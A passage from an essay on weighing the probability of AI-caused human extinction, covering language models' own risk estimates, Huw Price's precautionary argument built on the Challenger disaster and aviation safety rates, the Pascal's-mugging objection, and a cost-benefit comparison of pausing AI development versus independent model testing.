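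More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, a pattern that is harder to explain as mere repetition. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million units of input text to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Kauk considers whether capable models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but notes that the results don't show this. Expensive models may instead have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. Kauk proposes checking whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until somebody does that, the 241 answers add little evidence beyond the human writing behind them, which most readers of this debate have already taken into account.

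### Acting on a small probability

A reader who allows for silence, alarm and copying might end up with a figure from about 3% to 15%. For some decisions that difference hardly matters. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price is not an outsider, since he used to direct a Cambridge existential-risk centre, but his principle is standard in engineering and medicine. Emergency rooms, for example, examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing one heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy person.

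Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company Thiokol warned that freezing temperatures could make the booster rockets' rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials were openly scornful. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. NASA's managers had said they were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. In practice, the managers demanded proof that the launch was dangerous, when with lives at stake they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

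For AI, Price suggests a far stricter standard based on commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. An estimate of 3.6% is 360,000 times that limit. Ten silent and fully independent observers would lower the 10% estimate to 0.01%, which is still about a thousand times too high. It would take 21 to bring the estimate below the limit, and nobody has identified 21 institutions that study AI catastrophe without reading one another's work.

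Price concludes that influential voices such as the journal *Nature*, which had treated talk of extinction as fearmongering, need extraordinary confidence to dismiss such a danger. His reasoning makes the argument from silence much less useful as a justification for not looking further, which is how people usually use it. It doesn't show that the danger is likely, and he grants that major figures in AI disagree about it.

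The obvious objection is that this principle would require attention to any vast harm anyone can imagine. A stranger could claim that the world will end unless you hand over your wallet, and if the harm is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is right seems to justify paying. Philosophers who give great weight to the distant future face the same problem, and *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) devotes a section to the concern that its argument depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

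Price's limit of one in 10 million is low enough to cause trouble. Lewis, who defers to experts more than almost anyone, still puts the chance that extrasensory perception is real at about one in a million and the chance that someone has achieved cold fusion at about one in 100,000, both well above Price's limit. People cannot reliably tell a one-in-a-million danger from an impossible one, so a rule that depends on the difference would require everyone to spend time on cranks' warnings. Precautions against one imagined disaster can also cause another. Halting AI might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and a small chance of that is just as easy to imagine.

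The objection is much weaker when well-informed people put the chance of the danger at 1% or 10%. Most people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, which still makes it far more likely than the stranger's threat. They also reached their estimate after weeks of study, whereas making the stranger's threat larger does not make it more credible. A sensible version of Price's principle would require some evidence of a danger beyond its size, and would require more evidence if the danger would take more time and money to investigate.

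Whether outsiders' lack of alarm should change a decision also depends on how much harm a precaution would do. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units, and a long pause in AI development would halve its probability but cause a loss of 2 units through delayed medicines and lost growth. The pause is worthwhile only if the probability is above 4%, since half of 4% of 100 is 2. A reader who puts the probability at 9% should support the pause and one who puts it at 3.6% should oppose it, so it matters a great deal here how far outsiders' silence should lower the estimate. Now suppose independent testing of new models would also halve the risk but cause a loss of only 0.1 units. Testing is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%, so both readers should support it.
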